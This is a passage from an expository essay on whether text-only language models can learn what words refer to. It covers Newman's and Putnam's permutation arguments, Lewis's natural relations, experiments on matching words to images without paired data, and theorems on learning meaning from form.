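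Someone with an atlas of these five countries can identify three of the codes. X17 is the only code with a single neighbour, so it is Portugal. Its neighbour, X4, is Spain, and Spain's other neighbour, X52, is France. X8 and X31 must be Belgium and Germany, but the statements don't settle which is which. Both countries border France and each other, so swapping them gives the same five borders. Two of the 120 ways to match the five names to the five codes are therefore consistent with the statements.

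Adding Poland, which borders only Germany here, removes the symmetry. The new code X60 has one neighbour, X31, which must be Germany. But Portugal and Poland now each have a single neighbour, so the solver has to tell them apart by checking which other countries those neighbours border, as in Carnap's railway example.

| Code | Neighbours | How many neighbours each of those has | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
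| X17 | 1 | 2 | Portugal |
| X4 | 2 | 1, 3 | Spain |
| X52 | 3 | 2, 2, 3 | France |
| X8 | 2 | 3, 3 | Belgium |
| X31 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Germany |
| X60 | 1 | 3 | Poland |

No two codes have the same numbers, so only one of the 720 possible matchings fits.

The real map of borders has symmetries too. San Marino and Vatican City each border only Italy, while Iceland, Japan and Madagascar have no land borders. Other relations distinguish these countries. For example, the pope lives in Vatican City, not San Marino. People have written about so many relations among countries that an exact symmetry is unlikely to remain in a large library.

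A more practical problem is that word associations reflect real relations only roughly, as the newspaper maps of American cities showed. If two countries have similar patterns of relations, errors of this size could make the wrong matching look better than the right one. Søgaard's proposal for matching words to pictures without labelled pairs faces the same problem.

### Any six objects will do

Carnap's solver can inspect the railways, and the person decoding the borders has an atlas. A learner with only the coded statements can work out that X17 differs from every other code. But it can't tell that X17 is a country, or that "borders" has anything to do with land, because the same pattern could describe which of six colleagues have lunch together.

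In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of whatever we don't perceive, and showed how little structure alone reveals about the world. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that any two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other.

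Newman objected that we say almost nothing about the world when we claim that *some* relation gives it a certain structure. For example, we can pair a cup, a pen, a key, a coin, a stamp and a spoon, in that order, with Portugal, Spain, France, Belgium, Germany and Poland. We can then define a relation that holds between the cup and the pen, the pen and the key, the key and the coin, the key and the stamp, the coin and the stamp, and the stamp and the spoon, but between no other pairs. Under this relation, the objects have the same structure as the borders between the six countries. We could do this with any six objects, so if we know only that *some* relation with this pattern holds among six things, we know only how many there are.

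Newman anticipated the objection that a list of pairs isn't a real relation. Suppose four things are named *a*, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that links *a* to each of the others but doesn't link the others to each other. "Has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and it is more than a list of pairs. The relation is trivial, but to exclude it we would have to distinguish trivial relations from important ones. Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world when we know nothing about the relations except which things they connect.

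He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested that it could be nearness in a chain of causes. Our knowledge of the world would then not be purely structural.

Carnap ran into the same problem in the same year. He had built his system on one relation, a remembered similarity between experiences, and wanted to define even that by its structure. To exclude artificial relations with the same structure, he required the relation to be "founded", meaning roughly that people can experience it as natural. He treated this as a notion of pure logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that fails because logical notions stay the same however one rearranges the objects, whereas rearranging them can turn a founded relation into an unfounded one.

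### When Portugal and Finland trade places

Newman's argument replaces the countries with other objects. A later argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam keeps the countries but changes which one each name refers to. Suppose "Portugal" refers to Finland and "Finland" refers to Portugal. "Portugal borders Spain" would then be false if "borders" kept its usual meaning, since Finland doesn't border Spain. But we can also reinterpret "borders" as a relation, borders\*, that holds between two countries if they would share a land border after Portugal and Finland traded places. Finland borders\* Spain, so the sentence is still true.

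We can change what names refer to without changing whether any sentence is true, as long as we reinterpret all the other words in the same way. Given any rearrangement π of the objects in the world, each name can refer to π(*x*) instead of its usual referent *x*. Each relation word then stands for a new relation that holds between π(*x*) and π(*y*) exactly when the old one holds between *x* and *y*. With 200 countries, the number of such rearrangements has 375 digits.

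*Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes Putnam's own example, in which he defines cats\* as cherries if a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats, and in all other cases they are quarks. With a similar definition of mats\*, "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the same possible circumstances as "a cat is on a mat". So even knowing when a sentence would be true isn't enough to determine what each of its words refers to.

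According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam suggested that "cat" might refer to cherries to reduce an opposing view to absurdity, without believing it himself. His target in *Realism and Reason* (1977) was metaphysical realism, which holds that even an ideal theory of the world could be false because we might, for instance, all be brains in a vat.

His argument would apply even to a library that contained every truth and no mistakes. A language model's tokens, hidden states and predictions would also be the same whether "Portugal" referred to Portugal or Finland, so better training could not favour the ordinary interpretation by changing the model's predictions. If something rules out Finland as the referent, it must involve more than the pattern inside the model.

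A description can introduce a new name without this problem if the words in the description already have referents. In Lewis (1984), *Putnam's Paradox*, for example, a detective introduces "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain crimes. The coded-city experiment had the same form, since GPT-3.5 had to connect a few new codes to names it had already learned. The problem arises when descriptions have to supply referents for the whole vocabulary at once. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating this argument.

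### Natural relations

Lewis accepted that descriptions alone can't fix the referents of a whole language, but he thought something else must. He proposed that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because they reflect real similarities and differences in the world. Books, for example, have something in common, whereas most possible classes are arbitrary collections. On this view, "borders" doesn't mean borders\*, because Finland borders\* Spain but not Sweden, and no natural feature of the land explains why.

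For Lewis, naturalness is a matter of degree. An object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate for reference, but he points out that it can be referred to, since he has just done so. He thinks the correct interpretation best balances choosing natural referents with making what people say true.

Putnam's reply to any such proposal was that adding "words refer to natural things" to our theory only adds more words, and he could reinterpret "natural" along with the rest. Lewis answered that this confuses a constraint with a statement of it. The referents must actually be natural, and it isn't enough for some interpretation to make the sentence about naturalness true. This is a good answer if the world has natural divisions, which Lewis had to assume.

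Lewis's proposal works less well when the candidate referents are similar. He admits that a rabbit's undetached parts may be almost as natural as the rabbit. Treaties and wars set countries' boundaries, so naturalness is unlikely to settle whether "Portugal" refers to the land alone or also to the country's territorial waters.

Naturalness also doesn't resolve the symmetry between Belgium and Germany in the five-country example, because the two countries can be swapped while "borders" keeps its ordinary, natural meaning. Only another relation, such as the border with Poland, distinguishes them.

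Requiring the relations to be natural doesn't help with exact copies either. Suppose there is a perfect duplicate of the Earth in a distant galaxy. Every general description in our libraries fits both Portugals, the relations are equally natural on both planets, and every country has a unique place in the pattern on its own planet. Yet "Portugal" in a Lisbon newspaper refers to the country where its journalists live. A pattern can therefore give each of its members a unique place and still occur more than once in the world. The difference between here and there, which Carnap dismissed as subjective, separates the two Portugals.

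### Pointing and history

*Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* defends structural knowledge against Newman by arguing that his objection defeats only the claim that *some* relation has a certain structure. On this account, scientists talk about the particular relation they are investigating and then discover its structure. They don't need a description that picks it out, just as a man with amnesia can know that he is in pain without knowing who he is.

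Pointing can anchor the names. In the five-country example, a photograph of Berlin labeled X31 would show that X31 is Germany, and so that X8 is Belgium. But this works only for someone who knows what "borders" means.

If the meaning of "borders" isn't fixed either, there are 720 ways to interpret the six-country map, one for each way of assigning the six names to the six countries. Fixing the referent of "Portugal" still leaves 120, because the other five names can be assigned in any order. Fixing the meaning of "borders" instead leaves only one. Fixing a single relation can therefore rule out more interpretations than fixing a single name, which fits Newman's conclusion that we need direct knowledge of a relation.

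Relations are harder to point to than cities. A traveller can point to a spot on a map and say "I am here", but that doesn't show which way to hold the map. *Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* suggests that people settle this through use, without any single act of pointing. The traveller might turn the map until its roads line up with the roads around her. Pointing also depends on something like Lewis's natural divisions, because a photograph of Berlin shows a street and some weather as well as the city, and pointing to it doesn't settle which of these is meant.

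This account persuasively explains how travellers and scientists, who deal with the things they talk about, refer to them. It is less helpful for a text-only model, which has never had to navigate a physical environment.

Many philosophers think that a word's referent depends partly on the causes of its use, so history may settle what the pattern of relations leaves open. People use "Portugal" because of a chain of events that leads back to Portugal, and not to Finland or to a copy of Portugal in a distant galaxy. Lewis thought that such causal theories often work but not always, and he preferred descriptions that mention causes. Whether a model's words can inherit their referents through other people's writing is a further question about causal theories. If they can, their history fixes the referents, rather than the pattern alone.

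### People face the same limits

Newman and Putnam were writing about people, who can perceive the world. Newman was objecting to Russell's view that perception reveals only the structure of the things that cause it. Putnam's argument applies just as well to someone holding a cat. Lewis uses the example of a cat called Nana, and asks why a supernatural grasp of her would do more to make reference determinate than holding her in our hands.

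These arguments therefore can't show that text-only models are at a special disadvantage. If Putnam's swap showed that a model's word "Portugal" doesn't refer to Portugal, it would show the same about a Lisbon taxi driver's word. If the driver does refer to Portugal, something besides the pattern of relations must fix the referent, and the question is whether the model has it too.

The relabelling argument also applies to the senses. Suppose an engineer shuffles the wires between a camera and a computer in a fixed way. A learner with no built-in knowledge of the wires would learn the same things under new labels, because a signal from one pixel doesn't resemble a dog any more than the word "dog" does. Babies do have some built-in knowledge of where their signals come from. A newborn turns towards a touch on the cheek, so that signal is connected to a place on the body before the baby learns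 any words.

People can also act to check what they think a name refers to. A traveller who suspects that X4, which has two neighbours, is Portugal can go there, find only one land border and realise she was wrong. A text-only model can compare a claim about X4 only with other text. That text may record what travellers found, but the model can't choose where they look.

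## Can words be tied to images with few or no paired examples?

A researcher could compare the representations of a text-only model with those of a model trained only on pictures. Photographs of cats look more like photographs of dogs than photographs of aeroplanes, and the word "cat" appears in sentences more like those containing "dog" than those containing "aeroplane". If the two patterns of similarity agree closely enough, a computer might match words to pictures without seeing any labelled pictures. Bender and Koller assume in their jumping-dogs example that this can't happen.

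### Three piles of photographs

An image model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, much as a language model does with words. Suppose a computer has three piles of photographs, A, B and C, and the words "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane". It averages the numbers for each pile and measures the distances between the averages, which are 0.3 for A and B, 0.9 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. In the language model, the distance is 0.4 between "cat" and "dog", 1.0 between "cat" and "aeroplane", and 0.8 between "dog" and "aeroplane". (All these figures are invented.)

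There are six ways to give each pile a word. To score one of them, the computer subtracts each distance between words from the distance between the matching piles, squares the differences and adds up the squares. For cat, dog and aeroplane in that order, this gives (0.3 − 0.4)² + (0.9 − 1.0)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.02.

| Pile A | Pile B | Pile C | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | aeroplane | 0.02 |
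| dog | cat | aeroplane | 0.06 |
| aeroplane | dog | cat | 0.42 |
| dog | aeroplane | cat | 0.54 |
| aeroplane | cat | dog | 0.66 |
| cat | aeroplane | dog | 0.74 |

The best matching is correct if A holds the cats and B the dogs. The match for the aeroplanes is fairly certain, but the matches for the cats and dogs are much less so. If the distance between "cat" and "aeroplane" were 0.7 instead of 1.0, swapping the cats and dogs would give a lower mismatch (0.03) than the correct matching (0.05).

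For any number of items, the task is to find the matching π that minimises

Σ (*X*ᵢⱼ − *Y*π(ᵢ)π(ⱼ))²

*X*ᵢⱼ is the distance between piles *i* and *j*, *Y* contains the distances between words, and π(*i*) is the word for pile *i*. This is a *quadratic assignment problem*. It is quadratic because the penalty depends on two assignments at a time, so whether "cat" suits pile A depends on which pile gets "dog". If each word had a fixed penalty for each pile, regardless of the other assignments, ordinary software could assign thousands of words quickly.

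The number of possible matchings grows very fast with the number of items. Ten items have about 3.6 million, and a computer can check them all. Twenty have 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second. Nobody knows a method that solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. A program can instead start with a guess and keep making swaps that reduce the mismatch, but it may end with a mostly wrong matching that no single swap improves.

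### More concepts, clearer signatures

Adding items makes the search harder, but it also gives each item more relations that could distinguish it. The psychologists Roads and Love (2019) proposed in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* that children might learn some words this way. A child who sees rabbits and hears the word "rabbit" at different times could connect them because rabbits relate to the other things she sees much as the word relates to the other words she hears.

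Researchers tested whether the information needed to match words to images exists, using word embeddings from 840 billion tokens of web text and similar embeddings of what appears together in nine million images. They shuffled the correct matching by different amounts and measured how well the similarities between words agreed with the similarities between their matches in the image embeddings. With 10 concepts, the rank correlation between this agreement and the share of correct matches was 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

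The remaining errors also tend to be between similar concepts. Confusing two concepts from the same group, such as pears and apples, reduced the agreement by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as pears and violins. A learner could therefore work out which words refer to fruit well before it worked out which fruit each word refers to.

A third source of information helps most when there are few concepts. Roads and Love used a score that is 1 if no wrong matching beats the right one and 0 if every wrong matching does. For 10 concepts, adding sounds from YouTube videos to the text and images raised the score from 0.50 to 0.61. For 59 concepts, it rose only from 0.945 to 0.954.

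Roads and Love tested whether a good matching would stand out, and left the problem of finding it to later work. They also had the advantage that people or software had already listed the objects in each image. The embeddings therefore recorded which objects often appear together, such as dogs and balls, and no model had to recognise a dog from pixels. They report that alignment was still relatively strong when they used a neural network that had learned from pixels.

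### A reply to the octopus

Søgaard's reply to Bender and Koller relies on the same idea, that people write about the same world they photograph. He illustrates it with a radio that receives only talk shows and has a one-pixel camera. From the contexts in which people use colour words, the radio learns that "violet" is closer to "purple" than "yellow" is to "turquoise". If its arrangement of the words has the same shape as the camera's arrangement of colours, it can align the two and identify which signal is yellow. This fails if the words are all equally far apart, because every matching then fits equally well.

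Søgaard's own experiment is weaker evidence than his argument requires, because it didn't test whether words can be matched to images without any known pairs. He used some known pairs of words and images to fit a formula for translating between the language model BERT and an image model, then tested the formula on other pairs. For 68% of the new images, the right word was among the 100 closest of about 79,000 candidates. This is far better than chance, and larger language models did better than smaller ones, so the two models clearly arrange things in related ways.

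A perfect match without pairs would show that a model had learned enough from text about how dogs relate to other things for unlabelled photographs to supply the rest of what it needs to pick out dogs. That would be a serious problem for the claim that text contains too little signal. It would also avoid much of Newman's objection, since the photographs provide a particular second structure and the learner can't simply invent one to fit. But the match would still need the image model, so it wouldn't show that a text-only model can pick out dogs by itself.

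### Six animals and four vehicles

*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) was the first large test without paired examples. It compared more than 30 image models with 27 language models on four standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 have the same ten classes, six animals and four vehicles, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 have 100 classes each. For each class, the researchers averaged an image model's representations of all the images and a language model's representations of several phrases containing the class's name. They then looked for the way of matching image averages to text averages that made the distances between classes agree most closely.

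With ten classes, random matching gets 10% right on average, and most of the models did better. The most successful image model was DINOv2, which reached 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10 with another. It also matters most for the argument because it learned from images without labels or captions. CLIP, another image model, was trained on images with their captions, so its successes are weak evidence about learning without pairs.

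Accuracy depended heavily on the search method. In one ten-class test, the matching with the smallest mismatch was entirely correct, but two existing approximate methods never found it and got only 34% and 38% of the classes right. Schnaus and colleagues wrote a solver that could prove it had found the best matching in problems of up to 40 classes, but not in one of 100. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so doubling the classes makes it take about 32 times as long.

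The results for more than ten classes need a more careful reading because the researchers used the *correct* pairing of images and words to choose the classes. Accuracy varied a great deal with this choice, so they looked for sets that were likely to work, selecting from the 100-class collections the classes whose distances agreed best under the correct pairing. The solver often matched images and words accurately for sets of fewer than about 40 classes chosen this way. Accuracy fell in larger sets, and on CIFAR-100 it fell more sharply for DINOv2 than for the other models.

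A learner with no pairs couldn't have chosen those sets, because choosing them required knowing the correct pairs. The experiment shows that such sets exist, which wasn't obvious beforehand, but it doesn't show how well the method would do on 40 classes picked at random.

Even the ten-class tests used some human help. To average the images of dogs, someone has to know which images belong together, though not what to call them. Schnaus and colleagues removed this help in a further test on CIFAR-10 by having a program sort the images into ten groups by similarity. DINOv2 and the better of two language models then labelled 51% of the images correctly without any labelled examples. That is well above the 10% expected by chance, but well below what a system trained on labels achieves. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to Bender and Koller's case.

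The matching may also rely on cues that have little to do with the objects. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled the correct pairing, agreement with the text fell steadily even with raw pixels or an untrained network in place of an image model. They suggest that images of related things tend to have similar colours, such as the green backgrounds of many animal photographs. Trained models showed much stronger agreement, so background colour can't explain all of it. A green background also reflects where animals live, which is the kind of shared circumstance that makes matching possible.

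### Sharks, salmon and the limits of translation

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in translation, where it is easier to analyse. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when a program could translate a language without any translated sentences. They were interested in sperm whale calls, but they explain the idea with Welsh. In their example, the only Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and the English sentences are about sharks eating salmon, salmon eating herring, sharks eating sharks, and herring eating tiny crustaceans.

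"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only word that appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in the English sentences. "Eog" appears with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". The solution depends on both languages describing the same food chain.

To see when this works, Goldwasser and colleagues model each language as a network of items, such as animals, with a link wherever one eats another. The program chooses the translation that produces the most plausible set of English sentences. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most of the order of

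log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of items in the target language, *r* the number in the source language, *m* the number of source sentences, and *d* the average number of links per item, a rough measure of the language's complexity. The common ground, α, is 1 if the networks have all the same links between the items they share and close to 0 if they are almost unrelated.

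Adding sentences reduces only the right-hand term. The other term stays the same because several items may have the same pattern of links, however much text there is. It shrinks only with a more complex language or more common ground, and if the common ground is halved, each item needs four times as many links to compensate. This fits Roads and Love's finding that matching becomes more reliable with more concepts, and it explains why a complex language could be easier to decipher than a simple one.

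The full formula includes constants that are too large for it to guarantee anything about the world's countries. For 200 countries and a single relation, with complete agreement, unlimited text and the most favourable density of links, it limits the error rate to about 11, but an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues found in simulations that a program could translate networks of only nine or ten items, and did so better when there was more agreement. The theory therefore shows what helps but is a poor guide to how much is enough. It also models only one kind of relation, while real countries have many.

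Another model in the same paper drops the assumption that sentences are built from parts. It relies on texts that are implausible in both languages, since a wrong translator will eventually produce some of them. For example, GPT-3 assigns "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father", so a translator that confused the two words would produce a detectably implausible sentence. The translation error falls as the amount of text implausible in both languages and the complexity of the source language increase, provided that the translator is simple enough. A translator with a separate rule for each sentence could make every translation sound plausible.

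Neither result accounts for the time needed to find the best translator, which is the main obstacle in matching images. Both also assume that a correct translator is among the candidates. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility of two beings talking through a wrong translator and both finding the conversation perfectly natural. This is a practical form of Putnam's worry, and the bounds imply that such a mistake becomes less likely as the languages become richer and have more in common.

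### Do images and text converge?

The *platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even across images and text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. If so, matching words to images without paired examples would become easier as models improve.

A common test starts with 1,024 images and their captions. For each image, researchers find the ten most similar images according to an image model. They then find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption according to a language model, and count how many belong to the same ten images. If the two models were unrelated, about 1% would match. Because the test uses known pairs, it measures how similarly the two models arrange the items, but not whether anyone could find the pairs without being given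 them.

Huh and colleagues reported that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of image models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of this apparent improvement could come from how similarity is measured. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, and with a fixed set of items this can raise the similarity score even between random representations. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so more layers mean more chances of a high score.

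To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly paired the images with shuffled captions and searched for the best layers each time. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, a real score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if it is below τ. A score of 0.30 falls to 0.07 if τ is 0.25, but only to 0.29 if τ is 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between the language models' ability and a measure that compares all the similarities at once fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the measure that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly match in which things they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement or even in how close the neighbours are.

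In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items are neighbours, while the global ones also depended on numerical distances. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they drew the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. These links also agreed, even after correction, and generally agreed more in more capable models. When the team also required the distances to match, agreement weakened both locally and globally. The models therefore seem to share a good deal of structure beyond immediate neighbours, but they differ on exact distances.

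This is only partly encouraging for matching without pairs, because the standard method compares exact distances. In Schnaus and colleagues' ten-class tests, using distances still worked better than using neighbours alone, with 70% against 59% on CIFAR-10 and 79% against 70% on CINIC-10. But lists of neighbours contain little information when there are only ten items, so the result could differ for a larger set.

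The correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with image models also depends on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report that another team had found no such correlation among newer models on short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. Herbst's team tested 21 language models on several sets of captions, and compared each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its agreement with an image model. The correlation was 0.66 for long, careful descriptions written by people, 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 for a set of short synthetic captions.

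Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation was still 0.59 after another model cut the long descriptions to a tenth of their length. The text apparently has to describe what the picture shows. The kind of ability also matters, since performance on school mathematics problems had no significant correlation with agreement.

Herbst and colleagues also found that, on good captions, image and language models trained separately shared just over 30% of their neighbours, more than CLIP's own image and text representations did. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, shared around 50%. The overlap between image and language models shows that photographs and their descriptions have much in common. It is weaker evidence about whether a word such as "dog" has the same neighbours as dogs do, because a caption describes one particular photograph and can also mention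 the grass, the ball and the weather.

### What a few anchors add

One labelled picture can help a lot, and it helps most when it separates items that relations barely distinguish. If someone says that pile A in the three-pile example contains cats, only two matchings are left, with mismatches of 0.02 and 0.74, so the computer can also be confident about the dogs. A label for the aeroplanes would be much less useful, because the matchings with mismatches of 0.02 and 0.06 would both remain.

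Several anchors also make the search easier. A program can describe every other word and pile by its distances from the anchors and pair each pile with the word whose distances are most similar. Each word can then be scored against each pile separately, which replaces the quadratic problem with a much easier one that ordinary software can solve.

Some words can't be matched to images without paired examples. North, east, south and west form a square, and four rotations and four reflections leave its distances unchanged. Text about which directions are opposite or adjacent therefore can't determine which of the eight arrangements is right. Knowing that north is at the top of a map narrows them to two, the correct one and its mirror image, and also knowing where east is settles which of the two is correct.

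In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models can use such anchors. They wrote small grid worlds as rows of numbers, with one number marking a position, and gave models a few examples labelled with words such as "left". The models then had to label other positions with words that weren't in the examples, such as "right". For the colour tests, they represented each colour by the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to display. The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could extend what it learned from the examples to several new words.

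GPT-3 might have memorised the answers, since web pages often list colour names beside their codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. If "north" is on the right in the examples, then "east" must be at the bottom. A model can work this out from the relations between the words, but not from memorised positions alone. GPT-3 did better in rotated worlds than in worlds with randomly assigned words. This suggests that it had learned from text how the words are related, and used the examples to map those relations onto the grid.

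The grids were text, so GPT-3 never connected words to images. Directions and colours also have an unusually regular geometry, so two or three paired examples can be enough to determine the rest. The experiment is good evidence that text can reduce the number of paired examples a learner needs, but a less regular vocabulary could require many more.

### Photographs of Portugal

None of these experiments matched countries or institutions to images, and there are good reasons to expect worse results. Photographs of dogs look alike because dogs do, but photographs of Portugal show beaches, trams, vineyards and football matches, and many could have been taken in Spain. A program that sorted unlabelled holiday photographs by similarity would probably group them into beaches and city streets rather than by country. If a person sorted them by country first, that person would be supplying most of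 the information the program was meant to find.

Flags are hard to match to country names, even though each country has its own, because the matching depends on similar things having similar pictures. Chad and Romania have almost identical flags, though the countries are on different continents and few texts discuss them together. Institutions are even harder. A photograph of a central bank shows an office building, and nothing visible in it shows whether the people inside set interest rates or sell insurance. Schnaus and colleagues similarly think "freedom of speech" is very unlikely to have matching representations in text and images.

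Country names would be better matched to a map. A language model's internal layout of the countries could be matched to their real positions by distance, with no names on the map, much as Carnap's traveller identified stations. Because the layout is irregular, a correct match would also show which way is north. But 200 countries are five times as many as in the largest problem for which Schnaus and colleagues' solver could prove that it had the best answer, and matching them would take roughly 3,000 times as long. The match might also be inaccurate. Even with the real coordinates to learn from, Barenholtz's probe of Llama-2 was typically off by hundreds of kilometres. A match might therefore put Portugal in the right corner of Europe but confuse Belgium with the Netherlands, since Brussels is less than 200 kilometres from Amsterdam.

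Common objects could also help indirectly, just as Harnad's reader uses "horse" and "stripes" to recognise a zebra. If matching ties "river", "bridge" and "coast" to pictures, a learner might use a description of Lisbon containing those words to recognise the city in an unlabelled photograph. Countries and institutions need longer chains of description. For example, a parliament is a group of people who vote on laws. Pictures can show the people and perhaps their raised hands, but not what makes the result a law.

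## What has been proved about learning meaning from text?

Bender and Koller's claim covers every learner and any amount of text, so only a proof could establish it. An experiment in which a model fails shows only that one learner failed. A proof needs exact definitions of the learner, its evidence and meaning, and Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues supplied some in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They started from the unit tests in public code, which Bender and Koller had conceded might reveal what Java programs do.

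### Asking which expressions are equal

The learner in these proofs can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, such as "2+2" and "4" in "_ + 1", rather than having to learn from a corpus. The answer it gets is always true. A large body of code would contain many of the same answers, since programmers mostly write assertions that hold, but the learner couldn't choose which ones. If a learner fails with this help, one that gets its assertions from a corpus should fail too.

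The learner must turn each expression into a representation. A second program then receives two representations and a context, and must determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context without making any more queries. If the second program is always right, the learner has achieved *emulation*. The same method must work for every language in a class, because the learner isn't given the language's identity in advance.

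A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same denotation (value or referent) in every context where it can occur. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, but Python is not, because the variable "x" can stand for 2 in one program and 7 in another.

Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is always possible for strongly transparent languages. Their method goes through a list of all possible strings, shortest first. To represent "2+2", the learner checks whether each string on the list equals it, stops at the first match, which is "4", and stores that string's position. "1+3" leads to the same position, so a second program can tell that the two expressions are equal by comparing the stored numbers. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the original expression. Checking equality in one context is enough because each expression has the same value in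 every context. The method is too slow to be practical, since ten digits and a plus sign make about 26 billion strings of ten characters, but the theorem is about what is possible in principle.

If this method were applied to names, it would give "Portugal" and "Spain's western neighbour" the same number. The learner could then tell that they refer to the same thing, but the number is only a position in a list of strings and isn't connected to the country. If "Portugal" and "Finland" swapped referents, as in Putnam's argument, the learner would receive the same answers as before. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system can't learn which object in the world an expression refers to. They ask only whether it can work out which expressions share a meaning.

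### A program with a hidden number

Emulation can become impossible when values depend on context. The proof uses short programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

Other programs have a different number in place of 7, or print True instead of leq(). M is a fixed number that may be infinite. The learner isn't told its value, and M appears nowhere else in the language. The learner has to represent "leq()" and "True" so that the second program can determine, for any number in place of 7, whether the two expressions have the same value.

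Suppose M is infinite. The learner queries 7, then 1,000, then a million, and the answer is always that leq() equals True. It must eventually stop and produce its representations. Suppose a million was the largest number it queried. If M had been 1,000,001, it would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. But at two million, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,000,001. The second program gets identical inputs in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The same argument applies to any method that stops after a finite number of queries, so emulation is uncomputable for this class of languages.

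This failure has little to do with learning from text, though Merrill and colleagues take it to strengthen Bender and Koller's case. Someone who could run the program on a real computer, without seeing M, would also learn only whether each number they tried was smaller than M. No finite number of tests can show that a pattern has no exceptions, and this limits people who can see and touch things as much as it limits a language model.

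The standard is also very strict, because one mistake among infinitely many contexts counts as failure. If the numbers go up to only a million, the learner can find where leq() changes by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this strictness. They also sketch an English version of the program ("There is a number. 7 is less than it.") and expect natural language to be harder than code, but they prove nothing about natural language.

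Disagreement between authors may be a more serious problem for real text. Suppose a corpus contains an assertion whenever at least one author believes it. An assertion that two sentences are equivalent then shows only that someone believed it. Merrill and colleagues prove that even with unlimited assertions, a learner may be unable to tell which sentences match across all the authors' beliefs. But real corpora contain more information, because a learner can count how many authors agree.

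### Two names for one state

Much of natural language isn't transparent. "The president" refers to different people in Lisbon and Paris, and even a name can break transparency when it appears in a report of what someone believes. Suppose a newspaper uses "the Holy See" and "Vatican City" as names for the same state, although international lawyers distinguish them. "She believes that the Holy See has a seat at the United Nations" could be true while the same sentence with "Vatican City" is false, if she doesn't know that both names refer to the same state. Philosophers call such contexts *referentially opaque*.

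Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, prove that a language with such contexts can't be strongly transparent if a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts. In a strongly transparent language, the two names would mean the same inside the belief report as outside it. The reports are otherwise identical, so they would have the same meaning, but one can be true while the other is false.

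This removes the guarantee that emulation is possible, but doesn't show that it is impossible. A learner could master a small non-transparent language by checking every case. The proof does show that a learner can't treat every context as equally good evidence about whether two names refer to the same thing. If it did, it might conclude from belief reports that the Holy See and Vatican City are different states. It has to learn that after words such as "believes", swapping two names for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true.

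### Training on equations

A theorem about what some learner could do doesn't show that training a neural network will do it. Wu and colleagues tested this with a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). They generated 819 million training sequences, mostly equations between formulas with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). Neither side of an equation was ever just T or F, so no equation directly gave a formula's value.

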